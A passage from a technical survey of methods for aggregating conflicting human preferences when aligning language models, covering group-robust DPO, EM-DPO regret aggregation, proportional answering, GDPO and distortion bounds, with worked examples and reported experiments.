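where φ(x, y) lists the features, θ_m holds the party's weights on them, and C is the fixed constant that keeps rewards positive. Parties may weight the features differently, but all their weights combine the same r underlying directions, with r much smaller than d. For example, every party might care about length, formality and political slant, each to a different degree. Training then has three steps.

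1. Fit the shared directions and every party's position among them to all the comparisons together, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
2. Around each party's fitted weights, draw a confidence set of other weights that the data do not rule out. The set is wide in directions in which the compared responses rarely differed.
3. Score every policy by its welfare under the least favourable weights in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

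For the Nash product, the score in the third step is

min ( V₁(π) · V₂(π) · … · V_M(π) )^(1/M), taken over all weights in the confidence sets

where V_m(π) is party m's average reward over all prompts. The same steps work with the average or the lowest V_m in place of the product.

This caution matters because the developer cannot collect more data during training. Suppose every utility in the running example is known from the data except group 2's utility of C, which is estimated at 0.5 but could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A worst-off rule that used the estimate would choose C. The cautious rule uses the lower bound of 0.1 instead, so it chooses B, whose lowest utility is 0.2.

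Learning the parties' rewards together saves data if there are enough parties. With high probability, the error in each party's reward is at most a constant times

√( ( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) / n )

where M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Fitting one party alone gives roughly √(d/n). With 4,000 features, three directions, 1,000 parties and δ at 5%, the quantity above n falls from 4,000 to about 320, leaving constants aside. With 100 parties it is still about 3,000, so there is little to gain.

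The chosen policy's welfare loss shrinks at the same rate, multiplied by a factor that is large when the data cover the best policy's responses poorly. The rate is the same for all three welfare functions, so a developer has no statistical reason to prefer one of them. With the Nash product, the policy is also approximately efficient, meaning no alternative could help one party substantially without making another worse off. These guarantees compare the policy only with others that always give the same response to a given prompt. In the running example, a policy of this kind that maximises the worst-off group's welfare would return C and miss the better mixture.

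The team tested the method on a small artificial problem with three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 parties in three clusters of opinion. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The joint method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two pooled baselines, one weighting comparisons equally and one weighting parties equally, still lost substantial Nash welfare however much data they had, so reweighting the parties did not make up for discarding which party made each comparison. The joint method's policy also had higher average utility and a higher lowest utility than the pooled policy, although the method optimised neither.

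The simulation drew its data from the kind of model the theory assumes and involved no language model. Zhong and colleagues describe their optimisation as computationally heavy and leave scaling it for future work. They also consider parties whose preferences run in cycles and so can't be represented by rewards. In this case, they average the parties' majority margins, subtract an allowance for uncertainty, and compute the maximal lottery.

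### Group robust preference optimization

Group robust preference optimization is easier to run on a language model, because it changes only the weights on ordinary DPO losses. Ramesh and colleagues write L_g(π) for the DPO loss on group g's comparisons and train towards

min over π, max over w of Σ w_g · L_g(π)

where the weights w_g are positive and add up to one. The best reply to any policy puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the policy has to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two sides:

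1. Draw a group, with chances proportional to the groups' numbers of comparisons, and draw one comparison from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp( κ · (N/N_g) · loss ), where κ is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the group's number. Then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Take a DPO training step on that comparison, multiplied by w_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups coming up less often. Because the multiplications accumulate, a group's weight depends on its losses throughout training. If developers train only the model's last layer and average the policies' parameters over T steps, the resulting policy's worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T.

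Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to give Nigerian and Japanese users different answers. A model with unlimited flexibility could satisfy every group separately, so the groups compete only because they share the network's parameters. In use, the prompt would have to name the group being served.

If the prompt does not name the group, the objective does badly on the three-group population. Groups 1 and 3 rank the responses in opposite orders, so any difference in scores that lowers one group's loss raises the other's by more. The highest loss is therefore smallest when all three scores are equal, and training returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform, group 3 gets a utility of 0.43, whereas always answering C would give every group at least 0.5. The DPO loss measures how well the scores predict a group's choices, so a policy that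 equalises this loss across groups may not serve the worst-off group.

Ramesh and colleagues ran their main test on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions that includes the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained Google's Gemma-2B model on 309 to 712 questions per country from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. This leaves out support for minority opinions within a country, since an answer that 40% of people chose can appear only as rejected when another answer was more popular.

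The experiment replaced the DPO loss with the squared loss of IPO and averaged results over five runs. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version lowered the highest group loss, raised the lowest group accuracy, and narrowed the differences between countries. Training gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. The method therefore corrected a weakness of the original model, which is useful but different from settling a conflict between stakeholders. In synthetic tests with two groups, the robust version also beat a baseline that only corrected for group size.

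Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that improving the worst group's result often lowers the average or the best group's result. They also say their method offers no significant advantage over standard training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They suggest a parameter that trades the worst group's loss against the average, but leave open how to tune it.

Later work makes such training more efficient or removes the need for known groups. Zhong and colleagues point to a projection method by Xiong and Singh (2025) that optimises nonlinear welfare functions over several groups more efficiently. They also point to MPO, by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), which combines policies already trained for different preferences. The 2026 version of EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, replaces loss with regret and infers the groups from the comparisons.

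### EM-DPO and min-max regret aggregation

EM-DPO is named after expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models to data from a mixture of unknown types. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that every rater belongs to one of K hidden types and that the prompts a rater sees don't depend on that type. They start with K copies of the reference policy and equal shares p_k for the types, use a rough clustering of the raters to make the copies differ, and then repeat two steps.

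In the first step, they estimate how likely rater i is to belong to type k, given that rater's recorded choices:

γ_ik = p_k · Π_j P_k(j) / Σ_l p_l · Π_j P_l(j)

P_k(j) is the probability of the rater's j-th choice under policy k's implicit DPO scores, and Π_j multiplies these probabilities over all the rater's choices. The second step sets each type's share to the average of γ_ik over all raters, then trains policy k with DPO on all raters' comparisons, weighting those from rater i by γ_ik.

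Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and a rater makes a choice that has probability 0.7 under policy 1 and 0.4 under policy 2. The probability that the rater belongs to type 1 is then 64%, and it rises to 84% after three such choices. Raters who answer many questions are therefore much easier to assign to a type than raters who answer one.

The K policies are not yet the product, since the aim is one policy that serves people whose type is unknown. Each type's reward can be read off its policy as β log( π_k / π_ref ), so the regret of a candidate policy π for type k is

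R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[ β log( π_k(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − E_π[ β log( π_k(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

One average is over responses from π_k and the other is over responses from π. The part of the reward that DPO cannot recover is the same in both, so it cancels. The researchers propose three ways to keep the largest regret low.

The direct method trains π against changing type weights, but each step needs new text from π and scores from all K policies. The method that needs the least compute mixes the finished policies. It records each type's regret under each policy in a table and solves a small zero-sum game for the mixing probabilities. If the three type policies in the running example always returned A, B and C, this game would give the mixture of 8%, 35% and 57%. Chidambaram and colleagues tested a compromise. It gives each rater the weight Σ_k w_k γ_ik, runs DPO for a few batches on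 all the comparisons with those weights, measures every type's regret, sets w_k in proportion to exp( κ · R_k ), and repeats.

This tested version only partly avoids the problems of pooling. It uses regret to weight the conflicting comparisons, but in each round it still fits one set of scores to the weighted pool, so it ranks responses by their Borda scores in a reweighted population.

The experiments used Mistral 7B, with β = 0.1 and five rounds of EM-DPO. The first dataset was again GlobalOpinionQA, with simulated users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, with answers drawn according to their country's response percentages, giving 48,000 comparisons.

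The second dataset contained 990 phrases scored on the "Big Five" personality traits. The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose the best-fitting phrase only once. They set the number of hidden types to four for both datasets, using a validation set with extensive preferences from known groups. A developer might not have such a set when the groups are truly hidden.

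Finding hidden types helped little on the opinion data. The best EM-DPO policy for each country correctly predicted 71% to 77% of that country's held-out choices, compared with 68% to 75% for a single DPO model, which was slightly ahead for Indonesia and Mexico. EM-DPO separated preferred from rejected answers by wider score margins, but when accuracy is similar, wider margins mostly mean more confident predictions.

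On the personality data, training with the true types reached 76% and 77% for the two opposite personalities. EM-DPO reached only 52% and 55% when each user chose between two phrases, and 58% for both when users chose among three. The poor result with two phrases was to be expected, because the paper proves that single two-way choices cannot in general reveal the types.

Combining the policies did more. The table gives the largest regret of any type, with lower values better.

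| Method | Opinion data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the type policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues' method reduces regret by 17% on the personality data and 46% on the opinion data. They write that it almost halves the regret on the personality data, but that comparison is with the equal mixture, a less realistic alternative than DPO.

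The method's reported regret is also zero there for three of the four types, even though the types disagree. This can happen partly because a penalty kept each type's own policy near the reference policy, so a combined policy that moves further away can earn at least as much reward by that type's measure. The regrets also depend on rewards that EM-DPO inferred itself, and it inferred four types in the personality data when there were three. Asking real members of each group which policy they preferred would be a stronger test.

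### Small, noisy and dishonest groups

The worst-off rule does not depend on group size, so a very small group can redirect the policy. Suppose group 3 made up 1% of the population and group 1 made up 69%. The rule would still return C 57% of the time, and the average utility would be 0.65, compared with 0.85 if the policy always returned B. Worst-group DPO loss does not depend on group size either. If 95 people always prefer one of two responses and five always prefer the other, training without group names returns the reference policy, just as it would if the split were 50 to 50.

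Supporters of the rule can answer that this is what protecting a minority means, and that a group of 1% may have a great deal at stake. That answer depends on the developer knowing that the group's stakes are high. Otherwise the Nash product weighted by group size is a safer choice, since it gives group 3 some of what it wants (14% of answers in the original population) and gives it less as the group shrinks. Zhong and colleagues leave it to someone outside the method to decide who counts as a party, how much weight each party gets, and which preferences are admissible.

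A high loss can also come from bad data. The lowest possible DPO loss is 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10 on every pair, and 0.69 for a group that splits 55 to 45. Even if the policy fitted both groups perfectly, group robust training would keep raising the weight of the second group, whose raters may be careless or nearly indifferent. Using regret instead of loss largely fixes this, because regret compares the policy with the best it could have achieved for the same group. If a group chooses at random, its best policy is close to the reference policy, so its regret is almost zero. But regret can't be used to distinguish raters who misread the instructions and chose the worse answer every time from raters who sincerely disagree.

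The worst-off rule also cannot detect exaggeration. Suppose group 3 reports a utility of 0 for both A and B, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.2. The rule then raises C's share of answers from 57% to 63%, which increases group 3's true utility from 0.65 to 0.69 and lowers that of the other groups. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods of this family, including Zhong's, do not generally make honesty the best strategy.

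Without group labels, developers also have to decide whether groups exist. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split votes reflect lasting differences between raters or indifference hidden by a forced choice. If 100 people have no preference between two answers and must pick one, about half will pick each, and the votes will look as if they came from two opposed camps. A method that assumes K types will still divide these raters into K types, and a rule that favours the worst-off group will then protect groups that don't exist. Repeated choices by the same rater help to distinguish the two cases, because only raters with a lasting preference choose consistently.

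### Each user's favourite as the yardstick

*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) proposes a way to get utilities for the Nash product from comparisons alone. The learner repeatedly shows two options to a fixed set of users and observes which one each user prefers. The method assumes that every user has a personal Condorcet winner, an option that the user tends to prefer to each of the others. An option's score for a user is twice its chance of beating that favourite. The favourite scores 1, because it counts as winning half the time against itself, and an option that never beats it scores 0. Since every user's scores are on this same scale, no user gains influence by stating larger numbers. The policy should maximise the product of the users' average scores.

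Their first algorithm works in three phases. It runs a tournament to find every user's favourite, compares the other options with those favourites to estimate the scores, and then plays the mixture with the highest estimated product. The second phase loses welfare because, to learn how much a user dislikes other options relative to a favourite, the learner has to show that favourite, even if everyone else hates it. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that for this reason the total welfare lost over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas the loss in the ordinary single-user problem can grow as slowly as log T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and log T is about 14.

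In simulations with ten users and ten options, this algorithm raised the worst-off user's total by 50% and lowered the average by only 3%, compared with an algorithm that maximised the average score. A baseline that picked a user at random each round and played that user's favourite option raised the worst-off user's total slightly more, but its average was 12% below that of the average-maximising algorithm.

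A test on real preferences used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The researchers grouped the rankings into five or ten clusters and treated each cluster as one user, whatever its size. The new algorithms came closest to the best Nash product in both cases. They also had the highest minimum with five clusters, but the random-user baseline was slightly higher with ten. Neither test involved a language model.

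The yardstick has its own weakness, because the chance of beating a favourite depends on how consistently people choose as well as on what they value. In the three-group population with a choice sharpness of 1, members of group 1 choose B over A 45% of the time, so B scores 0.90 for them. If every person counts as a user, the product is highest when the policy always returns B. If the utilities stay the same but choices become very sharp, members of group 1 almost never choose B over A, and every response but a user's favourite scores close to 0. The product is then highest when the policy returns each response in proportion to the number of people whose favourite it is, which gives 55% A, 30% B and 15% C.

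## The case for answering in proportion to the group

Returning each response as often as people favour it is also a target in its own right, and it requires no utilities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain definition: if 70% of a population hold an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time. Under the Condorcet target, by contrast, a majority of 51% gets every answer and the other 49% get none. (A maximal lottery also randomises, but only to avoid losing to another response.)

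For the three groups, the proportional policy answers A 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%.

| Policy | Utility of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Average utility | People who get their first choice | People who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 55% | 45% |
| Always B | 0.80, 1.00, 0.20 | 0.77 | 30% | 0% |
| In proportion | 0.87, 0.43, 0.27 | 0.64 | 42% | 33% |

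Answering in proportion is much better for both minorities than always answering A, and only slightly worse for group 1. Compared with always answering B, however, groups 1 and 3, which make up 70% of the population, gain less than 0.07 each, while group 2 loses 0.57. The proportions depend only on first choices, so they don't reflect that group 1 likes B almost as much as A.

A proportional policy is also less sensitive to small errors in measuring preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses but a sample of raters puts the figure at 49%, the Condorcet target switches from always giving that response to never giving it, while the proportional policy gives it 49% of the time instead of 51%.

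### Why ordinary training misses the shares

With only two responses, DPO answers in proportion if β is 1 and the reference policy produces both equally often. The score gap of 0.2 from a 55 to 45 vote then makes one response e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as probable as the other, which matches the ratio of the votes. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. It requires the ratio between any two responses' probabilities to equal the ratio of their votes, whenever one policy can achieve this for all pairs. They prove that this is possible exactly when the votes fit a Bradley–Terry model.

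The three groups' votes don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model, so Xiao and colleagues propose a further axiom, group preference matching. It divides the raters into subgroups whose votes each fit such a model, finds the matching policy for each subgroup, and averages these policies in proportion to the subgroups' sizes. A rater who always follows a fixed ranking is an extreme case of a Bradley–Terry rater, and the matching policy for that rater always returns their favourite. The averaged policy therefore returns A 55% of the time (from group 1), B 30% (from group 2) and C 15% (from group 3).

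Pooled DPO at β = 1 gives 35%, 47% and 17% instead. It averages everyone's votes before converting them to probabilities, so B benefits from the 55% who prefer it to C but like A best. The axiom requires converting each subgroup's preferences to probabilities before averaging, so B gets nothing from group 1.

The result can depend on how the raters are divided, although Xiao and colleagues state that it does not. Suppose half of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores. Treating everyone as one subgroup therefore gives each response a third, whereas treating the two halves separately gives A and C half each and B nothing. Applying the axiom therefore requires a rule for how finely to divide people. The natural choice is to treat each person as a subgroup, which makes a response's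 share the proportion of people who rank it first.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest a loss that would learn these shares. It replaces the recorded win rate of y against z with

p(y) / ( p(y) + p(z) )

where p(y) is the share of raters who rank y first. A would then count as beating B 65% of the time, because 55/(55 + 30) is 0.65. The fitted scores are the logarithms of the shares, so with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy the trained policy returns 55%, 30% and 15%. With β = 0.1 it would return A 99.8% of the time. The method also requires developers to know people's first choices, which they can learn by asking raters to pick the best of several responses but not, in general, from pairwise votes.

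### What the votes say about first choices

Suppose that in a different population, 40% rank the responses A, B, C, another 15% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A still beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B still beats C by 85 to 15. But C is now nobody's favourite, and the proportional policy would be 55% A and 45% B. A method that uses only the win rates must return the same policy for both populations, so it can't be exactly proportional for both.

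*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, works with the range of shares that the votes allow. Everyone whose favourite is y votes for y in every contest, so their share of the population cannot exceed y's worst result:

u(y) = the lowest P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z

The method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability of u(y) divided by the sum of all the u values.

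| Response | Worst result u | Possible share of first choices | Policy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40–55% | 48% | 55% |
| B | 45% | 30–45% | 39% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 0–15% | 13% | 15% |

The policy limits how under-represented any response can be. Given the votes, a response's true share is at most u(y), so the response gets at least π(y)/u(y) of that share. Making this ratio the same for all responses makes the smallest ratio as large as possible. In the example, the u values add up to 1.15, so every response gets at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of its true share.

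The estimate is sometimes exact. In the cycle where 40%, 35% and 25% of people ranked A, B and C first, their worst results are also 40%, 35% and 25%. Because these results add up to 100%, no other shares are possible, and the policy reproduces them.

### Proportionality and limited manipulation

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* turns these properties into two axioms. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some positive α. The value of α may depend on the population, and α = 1 means perfect proportion. Borda and the maximal lottery violate the axiom for every α, because each can give zero probability to a response that many people rank first.

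The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The method satisfies it with the bound

π(y) ≤ (w + 1)/2

where w is the share of people whose favourite is y. This is loose, since it would allow a group of 15% to obtain 57.5% of the answers, but the actual gains can be much smaller. If everyone in group 3 falsely reports a preference for A over B, B's worst result falls to 30%, and the u values add up to exactly one. C then rises from 13% to 15%. Under the Borda rule, a false report by part of group 1 was enough to change the winner from B to A.

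The policy also meets two older conditions. A response never loses probability when people rank it higher, which the maximal lottery does not guarantee. And the policy never returns a response z if everyone prefers some response y to it, because z's worst result is then zero.

Proportionality is harder to guarantee when there are many responses. Suppose every pair among M responses splits the votes 50 to 50. The votes then give no reason to favour any response, so the safest policy chooses each with probability 1/M. But half the population may still share a favourite, and that response then gets only 2/M of its proportional share of 1/2. The paper proves that no method based on win rates can guarantee a larger fraction for every population, so with 100 responses the guarantee is at most 2%.

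Near-duplicates distort the probabilities further. Each of the six wordings of A ties with the others, so its worst result is 50%. Together they get 83% of the probability, leaving 12.5% for B and 4% for C. A developer who wants the probabilities to match shares of opinion would have to group the wordings first.

### From proportion to the Condorcet winner

No policy can satisfy both proportionality and the Condorcet rule. When two responses split the vote 51 to 49, the Condorcet rule gives the second one nothing and proportionality requires it to get something. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a parameter s, which the paper calls β, and makes each probability proportional to

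u(y) · exp( s · u(y) )

At s = 0, the policy is the same as the one above. For the three groups, s = 10 gives A 77%, B 23% and C less than 1%, while s = 50 gives A more than 99%. In the limit as s grows, the policy always returns the response with the highest u. This response is also the Leader's choice in Stackelberg learning without penalties, so it is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

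A response has too many possible rivals to list, so the method trains a selector that, like the Follower, takes a prompt and a response and proposes the rival most likely to beat that response. The win rate against this rival estimates u. A second stage trains the policy towards the probabilities in the formula. One model can serve as both selector and policy, and training takes a similar amount of compute to RLHF and more than DPO.

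The clearest test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, with no language model involved. Each of its 50 runs drew 100,000 comparisons from those rankings. Under the new method at s = 0, the least well represented film got 49% of its share, while RLHF and Nash learning each left some films out altogether. Groups that misreported their preferences gained an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method at s = 1.

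Answering in proportion to the group lowered the win rate against a randomly chosen film from 78% to 60%. But this measure favours pooling, because the film with the highest Borda score is by definition the one that does best against a random film.

The three language-model tests used Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. In one, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of simulated raters wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. One of these tests used answers for a schoolchild and answers for a PhD student, and the other used friendly and unfriendly answers. The table compares the method at s = 0 with DPO. Each response or kind of answer has a ratio, which is the share it received divided by the share it was due. "Lowest ratio" is the smallest of these, and it would be 1 if the shares were perfectly proportional.

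| Test | Win rate, s = 0 | Win rate, DPO | Lowest ratio, s = 0 | Lowest ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Only the style test shows a sizeable improvement without much loss in win rate. The last two tests should have been easy, because with two kinds of answer one can calculate the exact shares from the win rates.

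The colour test also casts doubt on how well s controls the trained model. Because u lies between 0 and 1, raising s from 0 to 0.0001 should change the ratio of two probabilities by at most 0.01%. In the experiment, the win rate rose from 62% to 69% and the lowest ratio fell from 0.09 to 0.02. The formula can't produce changes that large, so much of the difference must come from the training. The researchers interpret such results as confirmation that s works, though they describe the experiments as initial evidence.

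### Predicting a belief before writing

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), the method of *No Preference Left Behind*, avoids inferring first choices from votes. It requires data that link each response to a belief, such as "the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change". The model first chooses a belief b and then writes a response y that expresses it:

π(y | x) = Σ π(b | x) · π(y | x, b), summing over the beliefs

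The first part of the loss trains the choice of belief:

KL( π(b | x), p*(b | x) ) − log π(b | x)

Here p* is the target distribution, usually the proportion of people who hold each belief. In practice the model begins its output with a special symbol for the belief, and the KL term compares the probabilities of these symbols with p*. The second part is the DPO loss with the belief b added to the prompt, so π(y | x, b) and π_ref(y | x, b) replace π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x).

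The preferred response y⁺ expresses belief b, and the rejected response y⁻ expresses a different belief. In the three-group population, "A is better than B" would apply when the model has chosen the first group's belief, and "B is better than A" when it has chosen the second's, so the two records no longer pull the same probability in opposite directions.

The main experiment used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote to express the possible answers. The researchers trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's belief distribution and the distribution of the country's answers, which is zero when the two are equal. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the distance was 0.07 to 0.09 with GDPO and 0.33 to 0.39 with DPO.

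Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, had already reached 0.12 to 0.14. Training a model to imitate examples rewards it for giving each answer as often as the examples do, so if they contain opinions in the right proportions, the model learns those proportions. DPO then reversed much of this gain, while GDPO added to it. Training with each part of GDPO's loss separately showed that the improvement in shares came from the first part.

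GDPO is weaker at writing text that expresses the belief it has chosen. A GPT-4o model classified its responses as expressing that belief only 47% to 63% of the time, depending on the country and the size of the model. DPO did worse in every case, but the opinions people read from GDPO may still not follow its well-matched distribution of belief symbols. GDPO also had the lowest distance and the highest consistency on Amazon film reviews, where the model chose a star rating and then wrote a review to fit it.

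In a smaller study, training on the shares of people who gave each answer worked better for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters directly on these shares. On multiple-choice opinion questions that the model had not seen, the average distance from the human shares fell from 0.22 to 0.13. On open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, a different distance measure, with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The model trained on the game show also lost some of its ability to write creatively.

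Matching the overall shares can also hide errors about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gives A half the time overall, matching the population. A model can make this error only if the prompt reveals the group, but prompts often contain clues to a person's country or politics. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method for building the overall distribution from separate estimates for different groups, without fine-tuning the model. The method's accuracy depends on how much the model has already learned about those groups.

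### A single answer from a mixed policy

A person who asks one question gets one answer, which does not show how opinion is divided. The proportional policy also gives only 42% of people their first choice, compared with 55% for always answering A, because it often returns B or C to someone who wanted A.

The case for proportion is stronger when people ask many questions. Over 100 prompts with the same division of opinion, members of group 3 would get their favourite answer about 15 times under proportion and never under majority rule. Proportion also keeps a widely used model from repeating one side's view to everyone. These are good reasons to use it on contested questions, but they don't help someone who needs a single useful answer.

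Another reply is to put several views in one response. Wu and Bodhwani call this aim Overton pluralism and distinguish it from matching the shares of opinion. Suppose everyone in the three groups ranks such a response, a balanced summary, second behind their own favourite. Its share of first choices is zero, so the exact proportional rule never returns it. Population-proportional alignment would return it 31% of the time, because its worst result is a 45 to 55 loss to A. That method can't identify first choices, which here helps a response that everyone finds acceptable.

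### Opinions the policy should not voice

If 10% of a population believe a dangerous falsehood about medicine, few people would want a model to repeat it in 10% of its answers. The same is true of abuse and instructions for crime. *No Preference Left Behind* lets developers set the target distribution by hand instead of copying the population's. As an illustration, the researchers used GPT-4o to find the principles behind 300 comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o found 23, including one against promoting illegal or harmful activities, which a developer could require the model always to agree with.

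This answers the objection, but the developer now makes a decision that was supposed to follow from the shares. It is reasonable to answer in proportion to the group on questions of value and taste, and to exclude false or harmful answers beforehand. People will still disagree about which questions are matters of value or taste.

### Disagreement within one conversation

A policy that draws a new opinion for every prompt can contradict itself. Someone who asks the same question twice may get opposite answers, and a series of answers may combine views that no single person holds. Suppose half the population wants higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants lower taxes and less spending. If the model draws its answers on taxes and spending separately, half of the pairs combine higher taxes with less spending or lower taxes with more spending.

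Developers could sample one opinion at the start of a conversation and keep it. GDPO makes this fairly easy because the belief is an explicit part of the output. For related questions, developers would have to sample a set of opinions together, which requires data on how people's answers to different questions correlate, not just the share of people who hold each opinion on each prompt. The person would also hear only one group's view for the whole conversation, which brings back the problem of giving a single answer.

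## What pairwise comparisons reveal, and how much welfare each rule loses

A developer who wants to follow the majority's choice or give proportional answers needs to know only which responses people prefer. Maximising welfare also requires knowing how much people value each response, which developers usually have to infer from comparisons alone. Comparisons contain some of this information because people choose less consistently when they care less about which response they get. The less information the comparisons contain, the further a policy can fall short of the best average utility.

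### Different populations with the same votes

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two responses, while another population is split evenly between people who strongly prefer the first and people who strongly prefer the second. Each response wins 50% of the votes in both populations. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison from each person is not enough to tell the two populations apart.

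In this example the confusion does not lower average utility, since both responses have the same average in either population. It matters for the Nash product and the worst-off rule, which also depend on how utility is distributed.

Average utility can also be impossible to recover. Suppose choice sharpness η is 10. About 32% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 68% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group almost always picks A. The second group is closer to indifference and picks B only 73% of the time, so the votes split 50 to 50. A has an average utility of 0.32 and B of 0.07. If the two labels were swapped, B would be the better response but the votes would still split 50 to 50, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases.

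Shirali and colleagues prove a general version by diluting a population with indifferent people. Suppose that with η = 1 everyone prefers A to B by 0.1, so A wins 52.5% of votes. Now let 1% of people prefer A by 10 and the other 99% be indifferent. The average gap is still 0.1, but A wins only 50.5%. If one person in 10,000 prefers A by 1,000 and the rest are indifferent, A wins 50.005%. The votes approach coin flips while the average gap stays the same, so no method with a limited number of anonymous comparisons can rank responses by average utility reliably better than chance. The proof assumes that utilities have no upper limit. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, the same average gap can't come from an ever smaller share of people, and a method can at least guarantee a fraction of the best average.

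### How inconsistent choices reveal intensity

Suppose 51% of people value response A at 0.01 and response B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is 0.49, about 96 times A's 0.0051. If everyone reliably picks the response they value more, A wins with 51% of the vote.

With η = 10, the result reverses. The 51% barely care, so they pick A only 52.5% of the time, while the 49% almost always pick B. A's win probability is 0.51 × 0.525 + 0.49 × 0.00005, or about 27%. B keeps its majority until η exceeds about 390.

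In the three-group population too, A's majority over B depends on the assumption that everyone chooses reliably. With η = 1, only 46% of the choices between A and B favour A. B also beats C, so B is the Condorcet winner as well as the response with the highest average utility. A has a majority over B only when η exceeds about 7.6. Majority rule and average welfare therefore select different responses for these people only if their choices are fairly consistent.

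Noise helps because it turns small utility gaps into nearly even votes. For small gaps d, the logistic curve σ(ηd) is close to the straight line ½ + ηd/4. If it were exactly straight, the average vote would give the average utility gap, and the developer could just count votes. The curve flattens for larger gaps because a person can't choose a response more than 100% of the time. Someone with a very strong preference therefore has little more influence than someone whose preference is just strong enough to make their choices consistent.

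This way of measuring intensity depends on why people choose inconsistently, because carelessness and indifference look the same in the data. In the 51 to 49 example, suppose the people who love B are in a hurry, so their η is 0.1 while everyone else's is 10. They now pick B only 52% of the time, and A narrowly wins again. The results on welfare loss assume a single η for everyone, so they are less reassuring if some groups find the task harder, read the responses in a second language or are paid per comparison.

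### Measuring the loss

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much welfare a method can lose when it learns from comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the method's policy)

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, while a distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people get a fifth of the welfare they could have had. The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same η, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. It treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors in generalising between prompts.

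Social choice theorists first defined distortion for voters who always choose the option they prefer. In that setting, with m options, the distortion of every rule that picks a single winner grows at least as fast as m², and Borda's rule and every rule that elects the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. When voters choose noisily, the worst case is much better and the bounds don't depend on the number of options.

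The central quantity is

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. When each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(η). Nash learning, which trains a policy to be unbeaten in pairwise votes, achieves exactly D(η). Pooled reward fitting does worse. Without a penalty for distance from the reference policy, it returns the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion lies between a lower bound that approaches η and an upper bound of D(η)².

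| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Pooled fitting, at least | Pooled fitting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | 17.7 | 100 |

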